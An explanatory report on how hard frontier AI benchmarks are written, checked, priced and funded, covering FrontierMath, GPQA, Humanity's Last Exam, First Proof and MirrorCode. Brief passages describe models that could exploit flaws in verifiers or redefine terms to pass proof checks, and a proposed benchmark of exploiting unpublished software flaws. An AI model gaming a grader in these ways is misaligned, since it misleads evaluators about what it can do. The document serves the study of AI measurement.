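# Markets and financing for hard AI evaluations and benchmarks

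## What frontier AI evaluations are and who takes part in making them

A frontier AI evaluation measures what one of the most capable AI models of its time can do, or how it tends to behave. Developers, the companies that build the models, advertise the results. Buyers compare them, and safety policies and some laws now refer to them. Easy tests no longer distinguish the leading models, so useful tests need questions that only specialists can write and check, and someone has to pay them for this work.

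### The parts of a test

A task is a single assignment for an AI model, and a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. For example, a retired auditor might write a task that gives the model a year of a small company's bank statements and its ledger for the same year, in which the bookkeeper has entered one payment twice. The model must state how much the mistake changes the year's profit, and the correct answer is £4,310. If the auditor and some colleagues write 200 such tasks and agree on a scoring rule, they have a benchmark.

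An evaluation is broader than a benchmark. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has funded several benchmarks, uses "evaluation" for the whole measurement process, including the test conditions, scoring and reporting. Usage varies, even in official documents. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union under the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses "evaluation" for a set of tasks and notes in a footnote that others call this a benchmark.

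The grader is the code, AI model or person that decides whether an answer is right. A few lines of code can grade the ledger task by checking whether the reply gives 4,310. If the auditor had asked for a memo explaining the error to the company's directors, the grader would have to be a human accountant or another AI model working from written criteria. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the trade-offs. Code is fast and cheap but can reject a valid answer in a form its programmer did not foresee. AI models can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts vary from run to run and need checking against human ones. Human experts are the most reliable graders and the most expensive. Graders can also mark good work as wrong. In one flight-booking task, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy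 that gave the customer a better result, and the benchmark counted it as a failure.

If next year's leading models all solve 195 or more of the 200 ledgers, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the top to distinguish one model from another. This can happen quickly. Anthropic reports that scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source software projects, rose from 40% to above 80% in one year.

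Contamination is a different fault, which occurs when a task's answer gets into a model's training data. If somebody posts the ledger and its answer on an accounting forum, and a developer includes the forum in the training data, the model can then produce £4,310 without having read a bank statement. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper on the economics of AI measurement, points out that contamination also hastens saturation. Contamination tends to affect easy tasks first, because copies of them circulate most widely, so most of the information in a score then comes from the hard tasks.

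The usual defence is a holdout set. The auditors publish 50 ledgers to show outsiders what the test is like and keep the other 150 private. The problems mathematicians wrote for FrontierMath, one of the best-known hard benchmarks, are also mostly unpublished. NIST, the US standards agency, goes further in a programme it set out in July 2026 in its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map*. It keeps the test data in a sealed environment, and developers can volunteer to have their models tested there.

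Developers publish many of the results in a system card, a report on a new model's tests and risks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that these reports often omit details of the test methods and sometimes do not name the outside organisations that did the testing, which usually work under confidential contracts.

### Writing, running and judging

A published result involves three jobs that people often confuse: writing the tasks, running them on a model, and judging what the score means for a release or a policy. Different organisations may fund each job. For example, a charity might pay the auditors, a developer might pay for the computing, and a regulator's salaried staff might do the judging. Official guidance divides the work in roughly this way. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science covers only running ready-made tests, not building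 them or interpreting the results. NIST's draft US guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, has separate parts for choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the scores.

A model's score depends partly on how the evaluator chooses to run the test. For example, if a model solves a given ledger three times in four, and the evaluator allows three attempts and counts any success, the model passes about 98% of the time. If all three attempts must succeed, it passes about 42% of the time. Both figures are correct, but a reader who sees only the first will think the model more reliable than a reader who sees only the second.

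Smaller choices in how a test is run also affect scores. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks and collects other people's results, tested a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and got an average of 55%, compared with the 65% Anthropic had announced. Epoch AI attributes the gap to differences in settings, but the exact cause is hard to trace because people who report scores often leave out the prompt they used. A few older models scored about 15% on the same benchmark, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not give their answers in the required format.

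If a model solves 190 of the 200 ledgers, someone still has to judge whether a bank should let it close the books unsupervised. Real ledgers can hold any number of mistakes, and nobody tells the accountant in advance that there is exactly one. Judging how closely the test resembles the work takes knowledge of banking as well as AI.

### Who takes part and where the money comes from

| Who | Part in the work | Money |
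|---|---|---|
| Experts who write tasks | Write questions and answers, and check each other's | Receive fees, wages or academic credit |
| Benchmark makers | Recruit the experts, assemble the tasks, set the scoring rule | Live on grants, sales, commissions or a parent organisation's budget |
| Developers | Build the models, test them, and decide which outsiders may do so | Pay for their own tests and for some outside ones |
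| Third-party evaluators | Build or run tests of models they did not make | Live on grants and, in some cases, fees from developers |
| Governments | Test models through public institutes and write rules that call for tests | Spend public money |
| Philanthropic funders | Pick gaps in testing and pay others to fill them | Give grants |
| Investors | Use scores, among other signals, to choose companies | Supply capital to developers and to some test-making companies |
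| Readers of scores | Choose models, report on them or regulate them | Mostly pay nothing |

One organisation can appear in several rows. Epoch AI makes benchmarks, runs them and publishes the results for free. Its money is mainly philanthropic, but some projects involve commissioned work. Developers appear in the most rows. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a survey of 75 system cards, classifies 68% of the evaluations in them as internal.

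Outsiders who want to test a model before launch need the developer's consent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access and in what form, and that researchers who probe models risk losing access or facing legal threats. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside the companies with privileges like an employee's. Even so, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes outside evaluation as still depending on the goodwill of a few companies.

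Philanthropies, researchers, governments and AI developers can all take part in a single evaluation, as they did with Cybench, a benchmark of computer-security puzzles. Open Philanthropy funded it after inviting proposals in November 2023 for benchmarks of AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Researchers put together the tasks, the hardest of which take people days. The British and American governments' taxpayer-funded AI safety institutes then ran Cybench and other tests on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which the developers supplied before release, and published reports of the results. Open Philanthropy cautions that Cybench measures a precursor of catastrophic hacking ability and does not directly test, for example, whether a model can discover the most valuable unknown software flaws.

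### Why a score is worth money

The most visible use of scores is advertising. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 benchmarks in the announcements for 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025. A few were common, such as AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems that appeared in nearly half of the announcements. But 146 benchmarks (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 appeared in only one release each. Developers also disagreed on what the popular benchmarks measure. Just over half of the announcements that featured LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, presented it as a test of programming, while others presented it as a measure of "reasoning" or, in one case, "cost-efficient intelligence".

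Developers also advertise with their own tests. Baack and colleagues found that 36 of the benchmarks were made at least partly by a developer that used them, and more than half of those 36 dated from 2025. Doubts about accuracy did little to deter developers from using a benchmark. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published literature contradicted the answers to about 29% of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. More than 60% of that benchmark's appearances in the year's announcements came after that report.

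The study leaves out system cards, where developers tend to report safety results, so it is evidence about what they promote, not everything they test. Its findings are mixed for anyone hoping to sell benchmarks to developers. A benchmark that becomes one of the few standard ones has obvious promotional value, but a developer that dislikes its score on a lesser-known one can choose from a couple of hundred others or create a new one.

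Buyers also use benchmark scores, with some unease. For *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), researchers interviewed 18 people across the City of Amsterdam, from data scientists to policymakers, about how they select language models. The interviewees struggled to relate leaderboard scores to their own uses for a model, but said they would be inclined to pick the highest-scoring model if they saw raw scores. *More than Marketing?* (2024), which also draws on practitioner interviews, concludes that most benchmarks give limited help with deployment decisions. Scores that buyers doubt can still influence a purchase because buyers have little else to go on. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), Dave, Truong and colleagues compare AI capability to a credence good, the economists' term for a product whose quality the customer cannot directly assess. They also describe capital flowing to developers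 with high scores, but as part of the framework for a computer simulation; they did not measure it.

Some buyers have reason to pay for better evidence. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns banks that the scores a developer supplies may be selective or hard to compare with a rival's. Its own model rankings changed substantially from one area of banking to another, and it suggests that a bank commission targeted tests where a candidate model looks weak. Banks might therefore buy the auditors' ledgers.

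Scores matter most in deciding whether a model is safe to release. In what Open Philanthropy calls "if-then commitments", a developer promises to take a specified step, such as tightening security or pausing the training of stronger models, if a model reaches a certain level of dangerous capability. Keeping such a promise requires a test that can detect when a model has reached that level. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that developers increasingly rely on outside evaluations to assess whether a model is safe to deploy, but typically give the evaluators limited access, information and time.

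Legislators and regulators have begun to write such testing into their rules. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites two examples. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance. These audits cover company practices, so they create work for outsiders beyond testing models.

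Many people benefit from a good test without paying for it. Once the ledger results are public, the bank, the regulator and every rival developer can read them, so each would prefer that somebody else had hired the auditors. The developer has the most immediate use for the results and often the money to buy them, but it also has the most to lose from a bad result. Evaluation Cards, a public catalogue of reported AI results, advises policymakers to treat a company's announced safety score as an unaudited claim. The financing of hard evaluations therefore raises the questions of who will keep paying for the tests and whether anyone can trust the results they pay for.

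## How experts write and check very hard test questions

The cost of a hard test and how much it can be trusted both depend on how its makers check their answers. Most benchmark makers follow roughly the same steps. They recruit experts, who draft tasks and try them on current models. Other experts solve the drafts without seeing the answers, and reviewers settle any disagreements. The makers then build a grader, measure how well people do on the test, and release it. Mistakes can occur at every step, and catching them takes more expert time.

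### From recruitment to release

Few people can write the hardest questions, and hardly anyone else can check them. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and the hardest take days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Because so few people can contribute, a benchmark tends to reflect its contributors' tastes. For example, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents 68 unsolved conjectures that the mathematician Thomas Bloom selected. Bloom admits to a heavy bias towards his favourite topics, and seven of the conjectures concern Sidon sets, which are collections of whole numbers in which every pair has a different sum.

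A draft question needs exactly one right answer, and question writers are poor judges of whether theirs has one, because they know what they meant. Suppose the retired auditor's duplicated payment of £4,310 included 20% sales tax, which the company can reclaim. A colleague who allows for the tax will say that the mistake changed the year's profit by £3,592, and that answer is hard to call wrong unless the task mentions tax. Truong's *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* sorts faulty questions into ambiguous ones like this, ones with a wrong answer key, and ones where the grader rejects a right answer, such as "4.00" when the key has "4".

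Benchmark makers often try draft tasks on current models and drop the ones the models solve. This keeps the test hard, but it also raises the share of tasks with mistakes. Suppose auditors write 100 ledger tasks, 10 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and the best model solves 80% of the 90 sound ones. Dropping every task the model solved leaves 18 sound tasks and all 10 faulty ones, since a model that does the sums correctly will not match a wrong key. The share of faulty tasks rises from 10% to 36%.

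The main defence against wrong answers is blind solving, in which a second expert solves the problem without seeing the first expert's answer. If the two answers match, they are probably right, although two experts with the same training can make the same mistake. The check is expensive because a problem that took its author days may take the solver days too. When the answers differ, someone has to work out who is right and whether the question can be saved. Review can also delay a whole project. Greg Burnham, who leads the benchmarking team at Epoch AI, personally reviews every problem for one of its mathematics benchmarks, and says this limits how fast the benchmark can grow.

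The grader can fail even when the task is sound. SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems, counts a model's code as correct if it passes an automated check. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the non-profit evaluator METR paid four people who maintain three of the benchmark's 12 projects to judge code that had passed. They would have rejected many of these pull requests (PRs), which are proposed changes to a program. The automated check measured something narrower than whether the code was good enough to use.

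A human baseline, the score that people get on the same test, helps readers interpret a model's score. Measuring one requires qualified people who have never seen the tasks. Few test makers can pay dozens of specialists to spend weeks on each task, so most guess the baseline for the longest tasks.

Benchmark makers decide at release how much to publish. Epoch AI has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so few outsiders can notice a mistake in the rest.

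### Four designs

Hard reasoning tests usually consist of text-only tasks that experts can solve within several hours and whose answers are easy to grade. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) calls this design obsolete because the best models now do so well on such tasks, and it advises benchmark makers to drop at least one of these features. The benchmarks below differ in which features they drop.

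| What the makers gave up | Examples | What decides whether an answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam, FrontierMath | An answer key written in advance |
| Experts who can already solve the task | FrontierMath: Open Problems, FrontierMath Erdős | A program written for the problem, or a general proof checker |
| Easy grading | First Proof | A panel of expert reviewers |
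| Tasks that take a person only hours | MirrorCode | The behaviour of an existing program |

### Questions with known answers

For GPQA, specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 multiple-choice questions. Other specialists in the same subject then answered them, as did highly educated people from other fields, who could search the web. The specialists got 65% right. The outsiders got 34%, not far above chance, although they spent more than half an hour per question on average. The gap is good evidence that the questions need expertise and that searching the web is a poor substitute for it. The 35% that the specialists missed is harder to interpret, because each miss could be the specialist's mistake or a flaw in the question. GPQA Diamond, the version developers usually report, keeps 198 questions that the specialists generally got right and most of the outsiders got wrong.

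Burnham thinks the effort was worthwhile. GPQA remained informative after the first reasoning models were released, unlike some mathematics tests that were supposed to be hard.

For Humanity's Last Exam, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, invited experts anywhere to submit questions and offered prizes for the best. A question reached human reviewers only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. Nearly 1,000 people contributed to the set of about 2,500 questions, which covers far more subjects than a small team could have managed. But filtering out questions that models could answer raised the share with mistakes, and the checking was fairly light. FutureHouse, which disputed about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers, pointed out that reviewers did not have to verify an answer in full if this would take more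 than five minutes. In their own follow-up, the organisers estimated that about 18% of the answers in biology, chemistry and health were doubtful.

FrontierMath, which Epoch AI launched in 2024, covers only mathematics. The model submits a short Python program that returns the answer, often a whole number or an algebraic expression, and the grader runs it for up to 30 seconds. The grader checks only the answer, so an error in the answer key makes it reject every correct solution. At launch, models could solve less than 2% of the problems. Mathematicians had reviewed one another's problems before adding them to the set, but second reviews of a sample still found errors in about one problem in 20.

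### How many answers are wrong

The true error rate was much higher. By May 2026, an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. Human reviewers then went through the set, and on 12 June Epoch AI released a second version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12, or 42% in total. The hardest problems seem to have been the hardest to repair, since Epoch AI removed seven of the 50 research-level problems in Tier 4 but only five of the other 300.

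A likely reason for the gap between 5% and 42% is that reviewers in 2024 were following someone else's solution, and it is easy to miss a small mistake in a long argument that way. By 2026, models were strong enough to attempt the problems independently, so their disagreement with the answer key was a useful warning. Such disagreement would have meant little when models were getting 98% of the problems wrong.

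Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that all models scored higher on the corrected version, while their rankings stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came top with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. The higher scores and similar rankings make sense because a wrong answer key penalises every model that finds the right answer, so the first version's rankings were more trustworthy than its scores. If none of the 147 faulty problems had a usable answer, a model that solved everything correctly would have scored 58%, and readers would have thought it still had much to improve. On a safety test with the same fault, a developer that had promised to act when a model reached 60% would never have had to act, because no model could have scored that high by answering correctly.

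Errors are also common in hard benchmarks other than FrontierMath. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, are broken. OpenAI screened the tasks automatically, had AI agents examine the suspicious ones more closely, and then brought in human annotators. Definitions of an error vary too much between these audits to rank benchmarks by error rate. Still, when auditors have closely examined difficult tests, they have found faults in a fifth to two-fifths of the tasks, and a buyer would be unwise to assume that an unaudited test has far fewer.

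Checking every question by hand is often impractical. MMLU, an older general-knowledge benchmark, has 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. Truong and his co-workers instead use the pattern of models' results to find faulty questions. Their method assumes that a single underlying ability drives performance across a test, so it flags questions that strong models miss and weak ones get right for an expert to check. The assumption is probably weaker for research mathematics, where a model may be good at number theory and poor at topology.

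Epoch AI has started to make auditing a separate activity. In July 2026 it advertised in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for a researcher to publish critiques and reviews of AI benchmarks, and in October Stewart (2026) announced a benchmark auditing initiative in the same publication. Most audits so far have come after developers had already advertised their scores.

### Problems nobody has solved

Test writers can avoid errors in the answer key by using unsolved problems, which have no key. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* announced a pilot called Open Problems, with 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. Their solutions would all be hard to find but easy to check. One problem is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular pattern of symmetries. Mathematicians believe that such a polynomial exists, but no known technique can find it. A computer can test a candidate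 quickly.

Other problems require a construction that works for every whole number, and no program can check every case. For these, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier tests it on numbers that have no known construction and are too large for brute-force search. Success is strong evidence of a general solution, but not proof.

The mathematicians who proposed the problems also guessed how long the person best able to solve each one would have to work full time to have a 50% chance of solving it. Their guesses ranged from a few weeks to ten years, and they warned that the figures might be no better than noise.

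By July 2026 the benchmark had 50 problems, and AI had solved three. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, an editorial board of three mathematicians screened the proposals for this larger set for interest. Even a problem in the lowest tier must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem in the highest tier would be a candidate for one of the year's best results in all of mathematics. Epoch AI retires a problem once somebody solves it, because later models could look up the solution. It therefore doesn't give models percentage scores.

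Nobody knows how many of the problems are solvable. For the pilot, Epoch AI aimed for problems that their contributors thought were at least 80% likely to have a solution as stated. It estimates that 10% to 40% of the problems in the larger set have no such solution, either because the required object does not exist or because it is too big for the verifier to handle. The verifier can check a proposed object, but not a proof that no such object exists. In Epoch AI's *Editorial Board Commentary*, the mathematician Daniel Litt concludes that we will never know when the benchmark is saturated.

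The verifiers take a lot of work to write and can be wrong. Epoch AI tests them on variants of the problems with known solutions and reviews the code with help from AI. Even so, it dropped two problems in July 2026 because their verifiers were too likely to miss a correct solution. Litt warns that a verifier may also accept a wrong solution, either because it tests something weaker than the problem requires or because it has a flaw that a model can exploit. Epoch AI therefore waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to the headline count.

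FrontierMath Erdős uses Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, so it doesn't need purpose-built verifiers. Bloom chose its 68 conjectures from 652 open problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised. The model has to prove or disprove each one, so a false conjecture works as well as a true one. A checking program called Comparator recompiles the submission in isolation and accepts it only if it proves exactly the stated conjecture from the permitted axioms. This stops a model from, say, redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true.

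The weak point is now the translation of the question into Lean. Erdős wrote in ordinary mathematical prose, which can be ambiguous. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project in which an AI agent disproved a claim of his about the "density" of a set of numbers under one reading of the word and proved it under another. A third reading is still open. For FrontierMath Erdős, 50 of the 68 statements came from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains. AI wrote the other 18 and Bloom reviewed them, but Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warned that errors might remain and said that Epoch was seeking further expert review.

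Writing a proof in Lean also takes work that has little to do with finding the right idea. When an OpenAI model settled an Erdős problem about distances between points, its proof took 18 pages of ordinary prose. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that Lean's standard library lacked. A model could therefore find a correct argument and still fail the task. Bloom regards the two FrontierMath benchmarks as complementary because Open Problems lets a model do mathematics without having to formalise it.

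In the first run of FrontierMath Erdős, five models each had one attempt at every conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68, and the other four models resolved none. With further attempts and larger budgets, Astra resolved five. The score therefore depends partly on the budget, which was hard to enforce. Epoch AI did not yet know Astra's prices and calculated its spending at about half the real rate. It later had to exclude a disproof of one of Erdős's oldest conjectures because the attempt had actually cost $405.

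Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that 17 of the 68 problems had solutions by 29 October, many of them from a single release of proofs by OpenAI. Epoch AI can still compare later models fairly by leaving out any problem whose solution appeared before a model's training data ended, but each omission makes the test smaller.

### Fresh problems and human referees

First Proof, a non-profit foundation, uses problems that its contributors have solved in their own research but have not published. Each problem therefore has a known solution that cannot be in any model's training data. The foundation publishes the full record after the test and writes new problems for the next batch.

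For the third batch, in October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten problems whose known solutions were at most 12 pages long. Each system had 24 hours and no human help. Thirty expert reviewers then met for two days at a Carnegie Mellon institute to grade the anonymised answers for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. Wrong answers lost marks, so they scored worse than no answer.

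ProofCouncil, software built on GPT-6 Astra, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888. Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a model whose weights anyone can download, cost about $2,000 to run and solved none. The gap between the Kimi K3 system and the other two is too large to be chance. ProofCouncil solved only two more problems than Astra, which is weak evidence for paying about fifty times as much.

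Human reviewers can notice things that a proof checker does not test. They judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's, and found the writing generally weak. However, their judgements are partly subjective, and people must repeat the work for every new system. In First Proof's second batch, two or three referees reviewed each of the 39 submissions, or between 78 and 117 reports in total. A model released just after a batch can only be tested on the next one, which has different problems, so its score will not be strictly comparable with those of earlier models.

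One way to reduce this burden is to use existing judges. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, official judges graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the students'. Epoch AI suggests doing something similar with law reviews, scientific conferences and short-story competitions, where people already judge each other's writing.

### Tasks that can grow

MirrorCode, developed by Epoch AI and METR, takes its answers from existing software. The model gets the documentation for a command-line program and a copy of the program that it can run but cannot inspect. It must write a new program that behaves the same way. If the documentation is unclear, the model can run the original on an input and check the output. This removes much of the ambiguity found in written questions, and the makers do not have to work out the answers themselves.

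They can also make the test harder by choosing a bigger program, without inventing a new kind of task. Possible targets range from utilities with a few dozen lines of code to systems with tens of millions. Whether this will keep MirrorCode ahead of the models is uncertain. Tom Adamczewski, its main engineer, said on Epoch AI's podcast that models had mastered many of the early tasks while he was still building the benchmark.

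The hardest task that models could definitely do at that point was to recreate a converter of about 16,000 lines of code for Markdown, a simple text-formatting language. Adamczewski guessed this would take an experienced programmer several weeks without AI, but he had no data and called the guess extremely speculative. Models had not yet finished programs of around 100,000 lines, though he thought they probably would if given more computing power.

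MirrorCode's precision also limits what it can measure. Few programming jobs come with a finished program to copy, so a model that does well on MirrorCode may still do poorly when a customer is unsure what the program should do.

### What AI speeds up

Adamczewski guesses that AI doubles the speed of his work on benchmarks, though he notes that people are bad at estimating this. Most of the help he describes is technical, such as writing and reviewing code for verifiers and turning conjectures into Lean. Models are also becoming valuable for finding faults in benchmarks, as the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro showed, although people still checked what the models flagged.

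Thinking of a good problem remains slow. Burnham finds that models are not much use at spotting mathematical questions that are at once unsolved, interesting and checkable by a program. Extra money helps up to a point, because a benchmark maker can hire more mathematicians to devise problems independently, but every new problem gives reviewers more work. Judging the worth of a solution can take even longer. Bloom says the importance of a result may take years or decades to emerge.

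Because models keep improving, a benchmark that takes six months to build may be too easy by the time it is ready. Burnham advises starting with a few tasks at the hard end of the planned range, testing current models on them, and moving on to another project if the models succeed. The retired auditor could write five ledgers and test the best models on them before anyone paid for the other 195.

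## What it costs to build and run a hard evaluation

Building a hard evaluation means paying authors, reviewers, programmers who write graders, people who take the test to set a human baseline, and people who later fix its mistakes. Most of this spending comes before anyone tests a model. Testing each new model then adds costs for model use, repeated trials and staff time.

### The price of a task

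Few benchmark makers publish their accounts, so the nearest thing to a market price is what developers pay for training environments, the simulated workplaces and problem sets they use to train their models. For Epoch AI's newsletter *Gradient Updates*, Barber and Denain collected information from 18 people at developers and the start-ups that supply them. Several put the usual price at $200 to $2,000 per task. Especially complex software engineering tasks occasionally sell for $20,000. Sole use of the tasks costs four to five times as much. At the usual prices, the auditor's remaining 195 ledgers would cost between $39,000 and $390,000.

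These prices for training tasks are a fair guide to what benchmark tasks cost because the two products are so similar. Each consists of an instruction and a grader, and needs somebody who knows the field. Some firms make both kinds, although an employee of one start-up guessed that requests for training tasks outnumber requests for benchmarks by ten or twenty to one.

Prices for training tasks are an imperfect guide to the cost of benchmark tasks, and are probably too low for the hardest tests. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails, so several interviewees wanted training tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time. A hard benchmark needs plenty of tasks that no model can solve yet, and fewer people can write those. Developers can also tolerate a few bad tasks among thousands in a training set, but one bad task in a benchmark of 200 visibly distorts the score. In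 other ways, the prices may overstate what a benchmark costs. They include the supplier's profit and supervision, which a university team may not charge for. Developers also have a reason to pay well for training tasks that work, because a faulty one wastes computing as well as its purchase price. Mechanize, a company that builds training environments, estimates that developers spend about $2,400 on computing for each task they train on.

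The price of a task may not include the software it takes place in. Barber and Denain cite about $20,000 for a replica of a website, and one interviewee put a high-quality replica of a complex product such as Slack at around $300,000. Spread over 300 tasks, the website replica would add about $67 per task and the Slack replica about $1,000.

The material for an evaluation sometimes costs more than the experts. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, described a request for a "hard mode" of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished software flaws. Canal said that building it responsibly would mean buying information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty flaws would cost $1 million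 to $2 million, not including the cost of writing a grader.

### What authors have received

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. That averages $200 for each of the roughly 2,500 questions in the set, but at most 550 of them won a prize. The other contributors worked for co-authorship of a paper with a very long author list. A benchmark on a famous subject can attract a lot of unpaid work this way, but it would be risky to rely on that for a less prominent subject such as bookkeeping.

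For FrontierMath, Epoch AI appears to have paid by the problem. Its job advertisements offered $300 to $1,000 per problem, depending on quality, plus a base of $2,000 a month for full-time contributors. At those rates, the 300 problems in the first three tiers would have cost $90,000 to $300,000 in fees. Epoch AI also advertised for a project lead at $200,000 a year for about seven months, or roughly $117,000, so one manager could have cost more than the fees for all 300 problems. This fits what Barber and Denain heard from suppliers. One founder said that finding experts was not especially hard, but managing them and controlling quality was.

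According to Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog, each research-level problem in Tier 4 came out of a research project that took a professor or postdoc several weeks. At $100 an hour, three 40-hour weeks would cost $12,000 for a single problem, not counting the cost of a second mathematician to check it.

METR offered task authors $300 for every hour a professional would need to complete the task, and had paid out more than $100,000 by the time it stopped accepting submissions in November 2024. At that rate, $100,000 buys about 40 eight-hour tasks at $2,400 each, or about ten 32-hour tasks at $9,600 each. As models master the shorter tasks, an evaluator paying by this formula has to buy longer ones, so it gets fewer useful tasks for its money even if experts never raise their rates.

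GPQA, an older benchmark of 448 science questions, cost about $100,000, or some $220 per question, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), an essay by a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity. By the essay's account, that price shocked many academics in 2024.

### Hourly pay, and who reports it

Experts' pay varies by profession. The trade site Outsource Accelerator reports that Mercor, a company that supplies experts to AI developers, seeks dermatologists at $250 an hour and poets at $150. At the dermatologist's rate, $2,000 pays for eight hours, which is not long to write a difficult case, have a colleague solve it and settle any disagreement.

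The most detailed pay data come from micro1, another company in this business. *The Benchmark Ceiling* uses micro1's records for over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. On average, they earned 15% to 25% more per hour on the platform than they reported earning in their main jobs. This premium was near zero for routine tasks. It was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience. For an accountant who earns $60 an hour in their main job, that difference is about $17 an hour.

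Micro1 sells this labour, so it benefits if customers believe that expert judgement is scarce and worth a premium. Mark Esposito, who wrote *The Benchmark Ceiling* with Liu Zhang of Harvard, is the company's chief economist. The paper's title page gives no affiliations. Esposito and Zhang had already written *No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) with micro1's founder and chief executive, arguing that demand for this kind of human work will persist even as models improve.

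The general pattern is still believable, since harder work usually pays more, but the exact percentages are less reliable. The full wage study was still in preparation in May 2026, and professionals who would have taken a pay cut presumably never signed up, which raises the average premium. The figures also cover only what workers receive, and a benchmark maker who hires them through micro1 must pay the company's margin as well.

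On this evidence, pay rises only moderately with difficulty. Even a 50% premium, the top of the range for the hardest work, adds far less to a budget than moving from tasks that take an hour to tasks that take a week. The hours per task therefore probably matter more than the hourly rate, although *The Benchmark Ceiling* treats the pay gap as support for its theory that replacing worn-out tasks gets ever more expensive.

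### Human baselines

A human baseline can cost more than the tasks, because the maker has to pay people for the full length of every attempt. METR's job advertisement *Contractor Software Engineers* offered $100 an hour plus bonuses of up to $150 an hour. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's minimum as $50 an hour, so a single attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that METR could find enough people, since many experienced programmers would have to quit their jobs to make time.

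METR has done without human baselines for most of its longest tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of these.

Two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work, which the essay on running out of benchmarks estimates would easily cost more than $1 million. That looks high for wages alone. At METR's advertised $100 an hour, the work would cost $320,000, or $800,000 with the maximum bonus on every hour. Recruitment, supervision and failed attempts could plausibly make up the difference. Even $320,000 is three times the total cost of GPQA, and it excludes the cost of creating the tasks.

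### What it costs to run a test

Running an agent is much more expensive than asking a model a question, because the agent may take hundreds of steps and each step uses the model again. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on nine benchmarks under common conditions, has unusually well-documented public costs. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that 21,730 of the leaderboard's runs with nine models cost about $40,000, or less than $2 per run, where a run is one attempt at one task. A researcher who independently reproduced the work spent $46,000.

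The average is a poor guide to the cost of any particular test. Running one agent on all of GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829. Part of the difference comes from the models' prices. Input text for Claude Opus 4.1, for example, cost 150 times as much as for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The rest comes largely from the scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and controls how long it keeps trying.

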